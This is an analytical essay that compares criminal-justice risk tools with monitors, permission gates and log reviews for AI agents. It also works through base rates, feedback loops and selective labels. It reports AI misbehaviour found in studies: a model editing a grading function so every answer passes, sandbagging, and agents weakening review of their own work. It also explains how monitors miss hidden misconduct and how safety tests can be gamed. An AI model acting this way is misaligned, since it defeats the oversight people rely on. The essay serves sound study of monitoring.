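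Suppose room A holds 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125, while room B holds 10 with coins labelled 0.6 and 10 with coins labelled 0.4. If the coins land heads at their labelled rates, ten people in each room get heads. But the false positive rate is 30% in A and 40% in B, and the false negative rate is 10% in A and 40% in B. PPV differs too. Errors can therefore be unequal even when the base rates are equal and the forecaster has done nothing wrong, because one room has more hard cases.

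The example shows that unequal error rates do not prove unfairness, but it is less clear how much follows for COMPAS. Hedden accepts that race, unlike a room, affects how people live and what goes into their records. Critics who wrote a reply to Hedden argue, in a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, that the coin argument does not apply to most automated decision systems in use today, and that some of the measures he rejects may be necessary for those systems. In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, Lippert-Rasmussen questions the special status of calibration, since people do not usually think a hiring process is unfairly biased merely because it lacks calibration.

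*Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (Hellman, 2020) makes the best case for comparing error rates. Hellman argues that PPV bears on what a judge should believe about a person with a given score, while fairness mostly concerns what the judge then does. Hellman therefore looks at the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate. In Broward County the ratio was 1.6 for Black defendants (45% to 28%) and 0.5 for white defendants (23% to 48%). COMPAS was more likely to wrongly flag a Black defendant who would not reoffend than to miss one who would, and the reverse was true for white defendants. Hellman treats such a difference as a reason to suspect that the data are biased or that the tool is adding to an earlier injustice, not as unfair in itself.

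For agents, this is probably the right use of error rates, to flag possible problems in a system that applies one cutoff to well-estimated risks. The equation helps to trace the cause of a gap. In the example of the two families, the different base rates account for the whole fourfold gap in false positives. If the company measured an eightfold gap with the same base rates, the other factor of two would have to come from less reliable alarms for A or from a higher share of its harmful sessions being caught. Less reliable alarms would suggest that the monitor is worse at interpreting A's way of working, a problem an engineer can work on.

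### Does equal treatment cost accuracy?

Critics of equal error rates often argue that a tool that must equalise its errors will release more people who go on to commit crimes. In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) reply that this effect is partly illusory, because researchers calculate it by scoring the tool against rearrest data. If those data exaggerate the risk of Black defendants, a fairness constraint that corrects the exaggeration will appear to make the tool less accurate. They also report that models like COMPAS amplify the racial bias in the data, and that a constrained model could predict violent crime better.

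This argument is consistent with the theorem. Unequal base rates create the conflict, and the 51% and 39% in Broward County measure rearrest rather than reoffending. If the true rates of reoffending were closer together, the requirements would conflict less. But this does not mean that constraints never involve a trade-off. When the recorded outcome is accurate and the groups do differ, equalising the errors without a better predictor still means making more of some kind of mistake.

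An organisation that uses agents can often find out which situation it is in by having reviewers judge a random sample of sessions from both families, blocked or not, without knowing which model was involved. They might find that sessions from both families were harmful about 1% of the time. The earlier figures of 2% and 0.5% would then reflect how people had labelled the sessions, and the organisation could aim for equal alarms and equal errors together.

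### Who bears a false alarm?

A mistaken flag from COMPAS harms the defendant, but when a monitor wrongly blocks an agent, the harm falls on the people around the agent, whatever claims the agent itself may have.

Wrongful blocks usually affect the user first. In the example, someone who runs 250 harmless sessions would be wrongly blocked about four times with family A and once with family B. Each block may require only a retry, or it may cause a missed deadline. The operator, the organisation that deploys the agent, has to pay staff to review alarms and loses the work that does not get done. The developer is affected later and less directly, if customers decide that its models are too much trouble. A ban reverses the order, because the developer loses the sale at once and the users then have to find another model and perhaps pay more for it.

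When a harmful action gets through, the harm often falls on a third party, such as a customer whose data leaks. An operator that bears all the losses from false alarms but only part of this harm has an incentive to set the cutoff too high, even if its scores are perfectly calibrated.

Differences between models can be unfair to people, because users do not always choose their model. A charity that can afford only the cheaper family A would face four times as many interruptions as a bank using B, although its staff are no more careless. Differences can also arise within one model. In the test by Ji and colleagues, auto mode blocked nearly four times as large a share of authorised actions on live systems as on development copies, so an operations team would meet more wrongful blocks than a development team doing the same amount of work. Higher stakes may justify some of that difference, but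 they would not justify a similar gap between employees who write requests in their first language and those who write in their second. A company that compared error rates only by model would not notice such a language gap.

Sending doubtful cases to a person may not remove the unequal burden. In *Unequal Uncertainty* (2026), Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues examine tools used in lending and in predicting reoffending that call for extra human attention whenever a prediction is too uncertain. The rule is the same for everyone, but predictions tend to be less certain for groups with less data, so those groups may face more delays and more variable decisions. The researchers compare hiding the uncertain prediction from the decision-maker with showing it alongside a warning. They think the warning is easier to defend under UK discrimination law, though they are unsure whether it leads to better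 decisions.

A newly released model is like a borrower with a thin credit history. A monitor tuned on older models may produce uncertain estimates of the new model's behavior and repeatedly prompt the user to approve harmless steps. Showing the user each estimate and the reason for the uncertainty would at least help them answer those prompts faster.

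## What happens to each gate when harmful actions are rare?

In the example of the two model families, harm occurred in 2% and 0.5% of sessions. The harms organisations fear most, such as a wiped customer database, are probably much rarer. When harm is rare enough, most of a gate's alarms are false even if the gate seldom makes mistakes.

### Predicting violence before trial

The Public Safety Assessment can attach a violence flag to a defendant, based on the current charge, age, pending charges and earlier convictions. *A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment* (Severson and Ferguson, 2024) compared the flag with court records for 22,387 felony cases in New Mexico in which the defendant spent some time free before trial.

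| | Cases | New violent crime recorded before trial |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 3,785 | 8.7% |
| Not flagged | 18,602 | 4.0% |
| All | 22,387 | 4.8% |

Flagged defendants were about twice as likely as the others to have a new violent crime on record, yet more than nine in ten flagged cases had none. The flag also missed most of the defendants who did have one. Calculated from the percentages, its false negative rate was about 69% and its false positive rate was about 16%.

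Combining the flag with the highest risk score helped only a little. *How accurate are rebuttable presumptions of pretrial dangerousness?* (Moore, Ferguson and Guerin, 2023) covers 15,134 released defendants from the same county. Of the 453 who had both the flag and the top score for new crime, prosecutors charged 51 (11%) with a new violent crime and 323 (71%) with nothing. The researchers call that 71% a false positive rate, though it is a share of the people flagged.

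They also tested laws that would presume certain defendants dangerous. Detaining everyone accused of a violent felony would have meant jailing about 26 people for each new violent felony charge it prevented.

These figures leave out the defendants judges kept in jail, and they cover short periods. In half of Severson and Ferguson's cases, the defendant was free for about 50 days or less, and more time would have allowed more new offences. A base rate also depends on the unit being counted. If an agent does harm in 1 of every 10,000 tool calls, makes 100 calls per session and never does harm twice in one session, then 1 session in 100 is harmful.

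### Axelsson's limit

The same arithmetic applies to intrusion detection systems in computer security, which watch a computer or network for signs of an attack. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, showed that under reasonable assumptions the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for such a system. According to the journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, the false alarm rate may have to be lower than anyone can achieve for most alarms to be right.

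As much as 99.998% of the activity a system monitors can be harmless, leaving 1 attack in every 50,000 events. At that rate, a detector that caught every attack and flagged only 0.1% of harmless events would still raise about 50 false alarms for each real one. Since it would already catch every attack, the only way to make half its alarms real would be to reduce false alarms to about 1 in 50,000 harmless events.

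### One harmful call in 10,000

Suppose that 1 in 10,000 of an agent's tool calls is harmful, and that its monitor has the error rates Anthropic first published for auto mode, 0.4% false positives and 17% misses. In a million calls:

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 83 | 4,000 | 4,083 |
| No alert | 17 | 995,900 | 995,917 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Only about 2% of the alerts are real. A reviewer who dismissed all of them unread would be right about 98% of the time, so reviewers would find it hard to keep reading them carefully. Reading all the alerts at two minutes each would take 136 hours.

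The monitor is still useful because a reviewer would read about 49 alerts for each harmful call, compared with about 10,000 calls in the raw logs. False alarms are also much less disruptive if each one leads only to a retry. In a million calls, a company might hardly notice 4,000 extra retries, but it would certainly notice that many extra investigations.

As Axelsson's result implies, catching more harmful calls would barely change the share of alerts that are real. Catching every harmful call would raise that share from 2% to 2.4%, while halving the false positive rate would raise it to 4%.

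### What a profile adds to a monitor

Bayes' rule describes how evidence should change a probability. It is simplest when written in odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is not:

odds of harm after an alert = odds of harm before × (1 − FNR)/FPR

The last term, called the likelihood ratio, is 0.83/0.004, or about 208. An alert therefore multiplies the odds of harm by 208. Odds of 1 to 9,999 become about 1 to 48, which is the same 2% as in the table.

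The violence flag has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.9, and the monitor's is more than 100 times as high. Yet the flag is right 8.7% of the time and a monitor alert is right 2% of the time, because new violent crime was recorded in 4.8% of the New Mexico cases, while only 0.01% of the agent's calls are harmful.

The "odds before" are where a model's profile comes in. Suppose the company also runs a second model, and its profile suggests that 1 in 1,000 of its calls is harmful. The same alert now raises the odds from 1 in 999 to 208 in 999, so the alert is right about 17% of the time. The table adds a third, still riskier model:

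| Share of calls that are harmful | Share of alerts that are real | Harmful share of the calls let through |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 2% | 1 in 59,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 17% | 1 in 5,900 |
| 1 in 100 | 68% | 1 in 580 |

A reviewer who has time for only some alerts should start with those from the riskier models. The last column shows that a call the monitor has cleared from the 1-in-1,000 model is more likely to be harmful than an unchecked call from the 1-in-10,000 model. A company that discarded the profile once it had a monitor would lose this information.

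The calculation assumes that the monitor makes errors at the same rates on every model, which may well be false. If the riskier model's harmful calls were harder to recognise and the monitor missed 60% of them, an alert on that model would be right 9% of the time instead of 17%. If instead the miss rate stayed the same but the riskier model was clumsier in its harmless work, and the monitor wrongly flagged 2% of that work, an alert would be right 4% of the time. Most of the difference in how often the models' alerts are right would then disappear.

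The likelihood ratio also depends on the kind of work. In the test by Ji and colleagues, auto mode's classifier blocked unauthorised calls slightly less often than authorised ones, which gave it a likelihood ratio of about 0.9. A block was therefore no sign that a call was unauthorised. No profile can make alerts from such a monitor informative, so a company would be left with whatever it believed before the alert.

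### Blocking the whole model

A profile gate that denies a model a permission blocks every call of that kind. Its false negative rate is zero and its false positive rate is 100%, so its likelihood ratio for any single call is 1. If 1 in 1,000 of the model's calls is harmful, the gate blocks 999 harmless calls for each harmful one, while the monitor blocks about five. For the 1-in-10,000 model, the gate blocks 9,999 harmless calls for each harmful one and the monitor blocks 48.

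A profile can still help a company choose between models. Suppose the two models make a million calls each, and the company bans the riskier one. The ban stops 1,000 of the 1,100 harmful calls (91%) but also blocks half of the harmless ones. Its likelihood ratio is about 1.8, almost the same as the violence flag's.

The ban also stops 170 harmful calls that the monitor would have missed. Blocking 999,000 harmless calls to stop them would be justified only if missing a harmful call were far worse than blocking a harmless one.

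A narrower restriction can block far fewer harmless calls for each harmful one. If all the riskier model's harmful calls are deletions on a shared server, and such deletions make up 1% of its calls, then one in ten of these deletions is harmful. Denying the model only the permission to delete on that server would block nine harmless calls for each harmful one.

This works only if the harm is concentrated where the restriction applies. One rule that Moore and colleagues tested singled out people accused of first-degree felonies, but only 6 of those 136 people (4%) were later charged with a new violent crime, compared with 5% of all released defendants.

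### Reading transcripts at scale

An organisation can also have a model read whole transcripts afterwards to look for misconduct. METR, which evaluates AI models, built a collection called MALT to test such auditors. It contains transcripts of agents doing test tasks, and people have labelled some of these transcripts for misbehaviour. In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) repeated METR's tests with its original auditors and newer models, including GPT-6 Astra.

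At a 5% false positive rate, the best auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking (cheating on a task's scoring) and about 80% of the sandbagging (a model hiding what it can do). Every auditor caught a case in which OpenAI's o3 model had edited the grading function so that every answer would pass. The sandbagging figure is less certain to hold in practice, because researchers typically produced the sandbagging by telling a model to sabotage its task and then deleting the instruction from its reasoning.

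A 5% false positive rate is high when harmful actions are rare. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, a news summary of the study, reports 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches, and a 98% detection rate for reward hacking by GPT-5. At those false positive and detection rates, the counts would be consistent with misbehaviour in about 3% of transcripts. If only 1 transcript in 10,000 contained misbehaviour, the same auditor would raise about a million false alarms for every 2,000 real catches.

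Having a second auditor check the alarms would help if the two made unrelated mistakes, because their likelihood ratios would then multiply. If each had a ratio of about 20, their combined ratio would be about 400, and roughly 4% of alarms would be real when 1 in 10,000 actions is harmful. But AI auditors may share blind spots. METR relied on them to investigate the Hugging Face break-in and found that GPT-5.6 Sol often uncritically accepted the view of the agent whose transcript it was reading.

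Hall and Thompson conclude that the auditors they tested are not a feasible way to catch nearly every case, but are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. An estimate is possible because an organisation that knows the auditor's error rates can correct for them:

share that misbehaves = (share flagged − FPR)/(1 − FNR − FPR)

If an auditor flags 8% of transcripts, with 5% false positives and 20% misses, the estimated share of harmful transcripts is (8 − 5)/(80 − 5), or 4%. This estimate also becomes unreliable when harm is very rare. Suppose the true share is 1 in 10,000 and the false positive rate is 5.1% rather than the assumed 5%. The formula then gives about 14 in 10,000, which is 14 times the true share.

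### OpenAI's alert counts

OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents raised far fewer alerts than these examples suggest. By March 2026, it had run for five months and covered tens of millions of trajectories, the records of agents' work. IT Brief UK reports that it raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many of which staff set off deliberately to test it. No real conversation reached the highest level, which covers behavior such as coherent scheming.

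That is about seven alerts a day, few enough for people to read. Even if every alert had been false, the false positive rate would have been below 1 in 10,000. At a false positive rate of 0.4% per trajectory, 20 million harmless trajectories would have produced 80,000 false alerts, or more than 500 a day.

The low number of alerts does not show how much the monitor missed, since a monitor can raise few alerts because it is accurate or because it has a high alert threshold. OpenAI did find that the monitor had flagged every interaction that employees reported separately, along with others they had not reported. This is good evidence that it catches misconduct employees notice, but weaker evidence that it catches misconduct an agent hides well.

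### How many clean tests are enough?

To use a profile as the starting odds, a company has to know roughly how often the model does harm. Rare harm makes this hard to find out by testing. If a model fails with probability *p* on each of *n* independent tests, the chance that it passes them all is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5%, for the usual 95% confidence level, gives the 3/*n* rule of thumb from the discussion of Astra's coding tasks:

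(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. A company needs 3,000 tests without a failure to conclude that a model does harm less than once in 1,000 calls, and 30,000 for once in 10,000. A single failure raises the bound from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*.

Many test suites are much smaller than that. A model that does harm in 1 of 10,000 calls would pass 300 tests without a failure 97% of the time, and one that does harm in 1 of 1,000 would do so 74% of the time. A clean record on 300 tests therefore multiplies the odds that the company has the safer model by only 1.3. With 3,000 tests, the two models would pass without a failure 74% and 5% of the time, and a clean record would multiply the odds by about 15.

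Records of real work can be larger, but they can still be too small to establish very low rates. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, used a model to look for sessions in which a coding agent had weakened the review or monitoring of its work without permission. Severe cases made up 1.9% of 4,990 sessions in a public collection and 0.0% of 3,671 sessions at Transluce, where Zhang works. Because of rounding, 0.0% could mean no cases or one. The upper bound on the rate would be about 1 in 1,200 with no cases and about 1 in 780 with one. Both are far too high to establish a rate of 1 in 10,000.

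The users and their work differed between the two collections, so the gap between them is also a reason not to treat a base rate as a fixed property of a model. Zhang cautions against comparing models on these figures, because each model worked on a different, non-random set of sessions. A company that took its base rate from someone else's traffic could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, which is enough to change how often an alert is right from 2% to 17%.

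The 3/*n* bound also assumes that the tests resemble real use and that someone would notice a failure. Running the same ten scenarios 300 times each gives 3,000 results but covers only ten situations. If a monitor would recognise only a fraction *d* of failures, the bound becomes 3/(*nd*). If OpenAI's record of no alerts at the highest level covered, say, 20 million trajectories, the upper bound on the rate would be about 1 in 7 million with a perfect monitor, but about 1 in 700,000 with one that caught a tenth of such cases.

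A company can learn faster from alerts in ordinary use if people check them. In 100,000 calls to each model, the monitor that misses 17% of harmful actions would raise about 83 real alerts for the 1-in-1,000 model and eight for the 1-in-10,000 model, along with about 400 false alerts for each. By reading those alerts, the company would soon learn which model was riskier, but it would have to give both models the permission first.

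## Can a gate produce the evidence that seems to confirm it?

An organisation that updates a model's profile from its incident record relies partly on data its own gates produced. Staff find incidents in the logs they read, and they tend to read more logs from models they already distrust. The extra incidents raise those models' risk scores, which leads to more reviews. This feedback loop can keep a model's score high even if the model is no worse than the others. The best-known demonstration of such a loop uses police records from Oakland, California.

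### Drug crime in Oakland

In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac compared two maps of drug crime in the city. One showed drug arrests from 2010. The other showed estimates of how many people in each grid square used illegal drugs, based on a 2011 national health survey and a synthetic population, an artificial set of residents that matched the city's demographics.

Drug arrests clustered around West Oakland and International Boulevard, where most residents were non-white and had low incomes. These neighbourhoods had about 200 times as many as other areas. Estimated drug use was spread much more evenly, and varied mainly with how many people lived in each square.

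Lum and Isaac then ran an algorithm published by PredPol, a company that sold crime forecasts to police. The algorithm assumes that a crime makes others nearby more likely, somewhat as an earthquake makes aftershocks more likely, and picks the squares with the highest predicted rates for the next day. For each day of 2011, they recorded which squares it would have chosen for extra patrols. Black residents would have experienced this targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate, although estimated drug use was roughly equal across the groups.

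That result does not yet involve a loop, because the simulated patrols did not change the records and the algorithm only reproduced a pattern already in them. To study a loop, Lum and Isaac assumed that police would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added the extra crimes to the data for later forecasts. The gap between the predicted crime rate in the targeted squares and the rate elsewhere then widened. Since the 20% was an assumption, the simulation shows how a loop could work but not how strong one would have been in Oakland.

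According to Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, PredPol replied that it did not forecast drug crime, because police can enforce drug laws selectively. In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum explains that the study examined drug crime because surveys offered an independent check on the police data. Lum adds that the loop does not depend on the drug-use estimates being right, since sending more police to some places would distort even a representative set of records. PredPol's choice of crimes probably does matter, though. Most people whose car is stolen will call the police whether or not a patrol is nearby, so the loop should be weaker for car theft than for drug possession.

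The Markup (2021) points out that the study also did not use forecasts PredPol had given to a real police force. PredPol's founders later studied Los Angeles and reported that the arrest rate for people of colour was about the same whether the software or human analysts chose the hot spots. This suggests that the software was no worse than the analysts, but both could have been affected by the same feedback loop, since analysts often work from the same records.

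### An urn with two colours

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) uses a simple model to prove why such loops occur. An urn holds red balls for the crimes recorded in one area and black balls for those recorded in another. Each day a police officer draws a ball, puts it back, and patrols the area it represents. If the officer discovers a crime, they add another ball of the same colour. An area with more recorded crime therefore gets more patrols, and only the area patrolled that day can add to its record. The model is generous to the police, since it assumes that officers discover crime at the true rate in the area they patrol.

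If the two areas have equal crime rates, the urn ought to settle at half red and half black. It does settle, but at a random share that depends on the balls it started with:

long-run share of A ~ Beta(starting red balls, starting black balls)

With one ball of each colour at the start, every long-run split is equally likely, so there is a 40% chance that one area ends up with more than 80% of the patrols. With 40 red balls and 10 black at the start, A's long-run share averages 80% and will probably be within several percentage points of that. An imbalance in the old records can therefore last indefinitely, even though the areas are identical.

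If the rates differ even slightly, the result is worse. Suppose an officer discovers a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. Ensign and colleagues want each area's share of patrols to match its share of crime, which would give B about 52%. Instead, B's share tends towards 100%. If the urn holds *r* black balls for every red one, then

odds that the next added ball is black = *r* × 0.11/0.10 = 1.1*r*

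The new balls always favour B more than the existing ones do, so B's share keeps rising.

The theorem does not cover how long this takes. If the urn keeps every record, the ratio of black balls to red grows roughly as the tenth root of the number of red balls. A's record would have to grow about 3.5-billion-fold for an even split to become 90–10. But if the police planned each round from only the previous round's discoveries, the ratio would grow by a tenth every round and reach 90–10 in about 23 rounds. Systems that discard old records can therefore become lopsided much faster. In one simulation with Oakland data, Ensign and colleagues gave each ball a 1% chance of disappearing after every round. Within 1,000 days, all patrols were going to the busier of two areas, which should have had 56.7% of them.

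Police also learn about crime from residents. Ensign and colleagues call these reported incidents, as opposed to the discovered incidents that officers find for themselves. Reports arrive from both areas every day, wherever the officer goes. Suppose the two kinds of incident count equally, and let *y* be B's share of patrols. With the same 10% and 11% rates, B's new records are proportional to 11 + 11*y*, and A's to 10 + 10(1 − *y*). The urn settles when B's share of new records equals its share of patrols:

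*y* = (11 + 11*y*)/(31 + *y*)

The solution is about 53.6%, which is close to the correct 52.4%. More error remains when the rates are further apart. For the two Oakland areas, the same calculation gives the busier one about 60% of patrols instead of 56.7%. These figures assume that residents everywhere report crime at the true rate, which is unlikely.

The proposed correction is to discount discoveries from places that officers visit often. If 90% of patrols go to A, the police should keep only 10% of the crimes they discover there, and 90% of those they discover in B. If *p* is A's share of patrols, and λ stands for an area's true crime rate, the records they keep are proportional to

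A: *p* × λ_A × (1 − *p*)

B: (1 − *p*) × λ_B × *p*

Both lines contain *p*(1 − *p*), so the new records reflect only the crime rates. Residents' reports don't need to be adjusted like this, because they don't depend on patrols. PredPol's forecasts fluctuated around the correct ratio when Ensign and colleagues applied this filter to the data going into its algorithm. Without the filter, the forecasts varied wildly from one simulated year to the next.

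With a 90–10 split and equal crime rates, the filter discards 82% of discoveries. The police could instead keep every record and weight each by the inverse of the chance that its area was patrolled, but then a handful of discoveries in B would have a large effect on the forecast. Neither method can help with an area that officers never visit, and the filter may fail if discoveries do not track the true crime rate.

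### Dividing 1,000 log reviews

The same thing can happen when people review agents' logs. Suppose a company runs two model families, A and B, and 5% of sessions with each contain an incident. Its staff can review 1,000 logs a quarter, and it allocates 800 reviews to family A and 200 to family B because four-fifths of past incidents involved family A.

| | Family A | Family B |
|---|---|---|
| Log reviews | 800 | 200 |
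| Incidents found | 40 | 10 |
| Share of all incidents found | 80% | 20% |
| Incidents per review | 5% | 5% |

The two families are equally risky, and the 80–20 split in incidents comes entirely from where the reviewers looked. But a manager who looks at the share of incidents will conclude that the company divided the reviews correctly, and will divide them the same way next quarter. If the company also sets permissions by incident counts, family A will lose some of its permissions.

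Incident counts can even make the riskier family look safer. If incidents occurred in 4% of A's sessions and 6% of B's, reviewers would find 32 incidents with A and 12 with B. If the manager then divided each quarter's reviews according to the previous quarter's counts, B's share of reviews would rise from 20% to 27%, pass half after four quarters, and exceed 90% after nine. The company would review too few of B's sessions at first and later almost stop reviewing A's.

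Dividing incidents by reviews fixes the original mistake and takes little effort, though the estimate for the less-reviewed family will be less precise. Ten incidents in 200 reviews are compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 9%. The comparison also requires staff to choose logs at random within each family and judge them by the same standard. If reviewers expect trouble from A and count borderline cases more readily, they might record 48 incidents instead of 40. Dividing by reviews would not remove this bias, and A's rate would rise from 5% to 6%.

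No published study has measured a loop like this in the monitoring of AI agents. The mathematics and the policing simulations give reason to expect one, but nobody knows how strong it would be in practice. A company could find out by reviewing some randomly chosen logs each quarter. If the targeted reviews made family A look worse than the random ones did, and the gap grew over several quarters, that would be good evidence of a loop.

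### What would a restricted model have done?

Extra reviews add incidents to a model's record, but a restriction keeps them off it. Suppose an operator forbids a model to delete files on a shared server, and no wrongful deletions follow. The ban may have prevented ten of them or none. If the operator treats the clean record as proof that the ban works, the operator will never find a reason to lift the ban.

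Courts have the same problem with bail. A judge who detains a defendant never learns whether that person would have returned for trial. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) examined this in *The Selective Labels Problem*. The labels are recorded outcomes, and they are selective because an earlier decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that the problem extends well beyond criminal justice, especially to decisions that screen people in or out.

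Selective labels can distort a statistical tool's estimates as well as a manager's judgment. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains that a model trained on the observed outcomes estimates something other than what its designers intended. A bail tool, for example, learns the risk only among defendants whom judges chose to release. Suppose a company lets a new model delete files only while an engineer is watching. The model's record might be excellent because the engineer stops most mistakes, and a tool that does not account for the engineer would rate the model as safe to run unsupervised.

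*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes a partial way around this problem for bail decisions. Courts often assign cases to judges almost at random, so different judges see similar defendants, but some judges release more of them. Researchers can therefore use a method called contraction, which starts with the defendants a lenient judge released and lets an algorithm choose which of them to detain.

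In an invented example, two judges each see 1,000 similar defendants. The lenient judge releases 900, of whom 120 miss court. The stricter judge releases 800, of whom 104 miss court. An algorithm ranks the lenient judge's 900 by risk and removes the riskiest 100, 30 of whom missed court. Of the remaining 800, 90 missed court, so the algorithm does better than the stricter judge at the same release rate. The comparison uses only outcomes that the court observed. In the real bail data, the researchers found that algorithms could outperform some judges.

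Contraction cannot show how many of the 100 people whom even the lenient judge detained would have missed court. It might have been none, some or all of them, so if the judge had released everybody, the overall rate could have been anywhere from 12% to 22%. Some researchers fill such gaps by assuming that people whom several decision-makers consistently reject would have turned out badly. That may be sensible when the decision-makers are experienced. But if several companies had banned a model because of the same rumour, the assumption would add bad outcomes to the data with only the rumour as evidence.

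Judges may also notice things that aren't recorded in the file. When they do, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) finds that the data generally narrow the answer only to a range. To get a single answer, the paper assumes that the recorded facts account for any link between the decision and the outcome, and that every kind of case has some chance of release.

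A blanket ban on a model fails the second condition, because the model never gets to use the permission. A company could get closer to the bail method by randomly assigning similar tasks to two teams, one of which lets the model do more. It could then use the lenient team's outcomes to judge the strict team's rules.

### A monitor trained on its own alerts

Action monitors can also create a feedback loop if a developer retrains them only on cases they flagged. Suppose an agent makes 100 harmful tool calls. Half are mass deletions, and the monitor flags 45 of them. The other half are precise commands aimed at the wrong target, and the monitor flags 5. Reviewers read the flagged calls and confirm the 50 harmful ones, so mass deletions make up 90% of the harmful calls the developer knows about.

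If the developer labels everything else harmless, the training data will contain 45 harmful wrong-target commands marked as safe and only 5 marked as harmful. The next version will probably flag fewer of these commands. The developer will measure a miss rate of zero when the true rate is 50%, because every call labeled harmful is one the monitor caught.

False alarms can also stay hidden if the developer counts every blocked call as harmful. A reviewer can correct this, but one who knows that the monitor blocked a call may be inclined to judge it harmful.

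### What it costs to break the loop

Someone has to review calls that the monitor passed. OpenAI says it evaluates its monitors by auditing current internal traffic, as well as by testing them on recorded incidents and simulated attacks. Recorded incidents can show whether a monitor still catches known problems, but only current traffic can contain a problem that nobody has noticed.

A developer with a layered system like OpenAI's can run such an audit by sending a random share of the unflagged traffic to the next layer. If the share is 5%, each harmful call that the next layer detects in the sample represents about 20 in all the unflagged traffic. The developer can then estimate the miss rate and add the missed calls to the training data, weighted accordingly.

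In the earlier example of a million tool calls, the monitor raised 4,083 alerts and missed 17 of the 100 harmful calls. Forwarding a random 5% of the calls it didn't flag would add about 49,800 calls, 12 times the number of alerts. On average, these would include less than one of the 17 misses, and there is a 42% chance that they would include none. If 1 call in 100 were harmful instead, the monitor would miss 1,700, and the audit would catch about 85 of them while forwarding about as many calls. Random audits are therefore good at showing that a monitor misses many harmful calls, but poor at finding the misses when they are rare.

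The next layer also has to detect what the first one missed. If it is a similar model with similar training, it may pass the same wrong-target commands, and the audit will then show no errors. Having people check part of the sample would help, but checking all 49,800 calls would take them about 1,660 hours at two minutes each.

Deep investigations cost far more. Hall and Thompson report that METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI usage to analyse the Hugging Face break-in. The agents had left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and 1.2 million file fragments from a message board. A routine audit would be less detailed, but the cost may help explain why companies do not read everything.

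Random reviews also take staff away from logs that look suspicious. Suppose targeted reviews find an incident 10% of the time and random ones 5% of the time. A company that makes 100 of its 1,000 reviews random will find 95 incidents instead of 100. That seems a small loss for a check on the whole system. But the 100 random reviews would yield only about five incidents, so the company would need several quarters of them to compare two model families.

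Reports from users and other outsiders are easier to collect, and like residents' calls to the police, they depend on what people notice rather than on where reviewers look. A user will probably complain about a deleted folder but may never discover that an agent read a private file. A family with more users will also attract more complaints, so a company should divide complaints by the number of sessions, just as it divides incidents by the number of reviews. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes using reasoning models to find and diagnose unknown kinds of misbehaviour from how users respond. This could pick up cases where a user is plainly unhappy but does not file a report.

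None of these methods shows what a restricted model would do with a permission it lacks. To find out, the operator has to let it act sometimes. If the model attempts 20,000 deletions and the operator allows a random 5% of them, the operator will observe 1,000. If 1 in 1,000 deletions is harmful, the operator should expect one harmful deletion among them. Operators might accept that for files with a backup, but few would for a live customer database.

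## How can each gate be gamed, and at what cost?

The calculations so far treat a gate's error rates as fixed, but people who know how a gate decides can change what it measures. Gaming a gate means doing this without changing the risk. For example, a developer games a safety test if it trains a model on the test's own questions and leaves the model just as dangerous elsewhere, but not if it passes by making the model behave more safely everywhere.

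The same worry came up in policing. *Muslim Profiles Post 9/11* (Harcourt, 2006) quotes Raymond Kelly, then New York City's police commissioner, who thought racial profiling on the subway was useless because it would work only if terrorists did not adapt. Kelly pointed out that the September 11 hijackers had shaved and gone to bars to blend in.

### When is a feature safe to use?

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes gaming as a contest between two players. "Jury" chooses a rule for accepting or rejecting applicants. "Contestant" learns the rule and may alter its features before applying, at a cost. Jury wants to judge Contestant by its original features, and has to choose a rule knowing that Contestant will alter them if acceptance is worth the cost.

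*Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (2021) writes Contestant's choice as a formula. Let *x* be the applicant's original features and *x*′ the ones it presents:

choose *x*′ to maximise γ*f*(*x*′) − *c*(*x*, *x*′)

Here *f*(*x*′) is 1 if the gate accepts the applicant and 0 otherwise, γ is the value of acceptance, and *c* is the cost of the change. A feature is therefore safe to use when faking it costs more than the permission is worth.

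Suppose a supplier's model is too risky to handle refunds, and permission to handle them is worth $20,000 to the supplier. Making the model safe enough would cost $15,000. These figures are invented:

| Evidence the buyer asks for | Cost of faking it | What pays the supplier best |
|---|---|---|
| A questionnaire about safety training | $500 | Give false answers |
| A public test | $8,000 | Train to the test |
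| A private test with new scenarios each time | $60,000 | Make the model safer |

The private test works because improving the model is cheaper than faking the result. *How Strategic Agents Respond* (2025) makes the same distinction between changing causal features, which is real improvement, and changing non-causal ones, which is gaming. It also assumes that improvement usually takes more effort, so gaming is easier at most gates. A penalty can help. If the buyer catches one false questionnaire in ten, a fine of more than $145,000 would make honest improvement the better choice.

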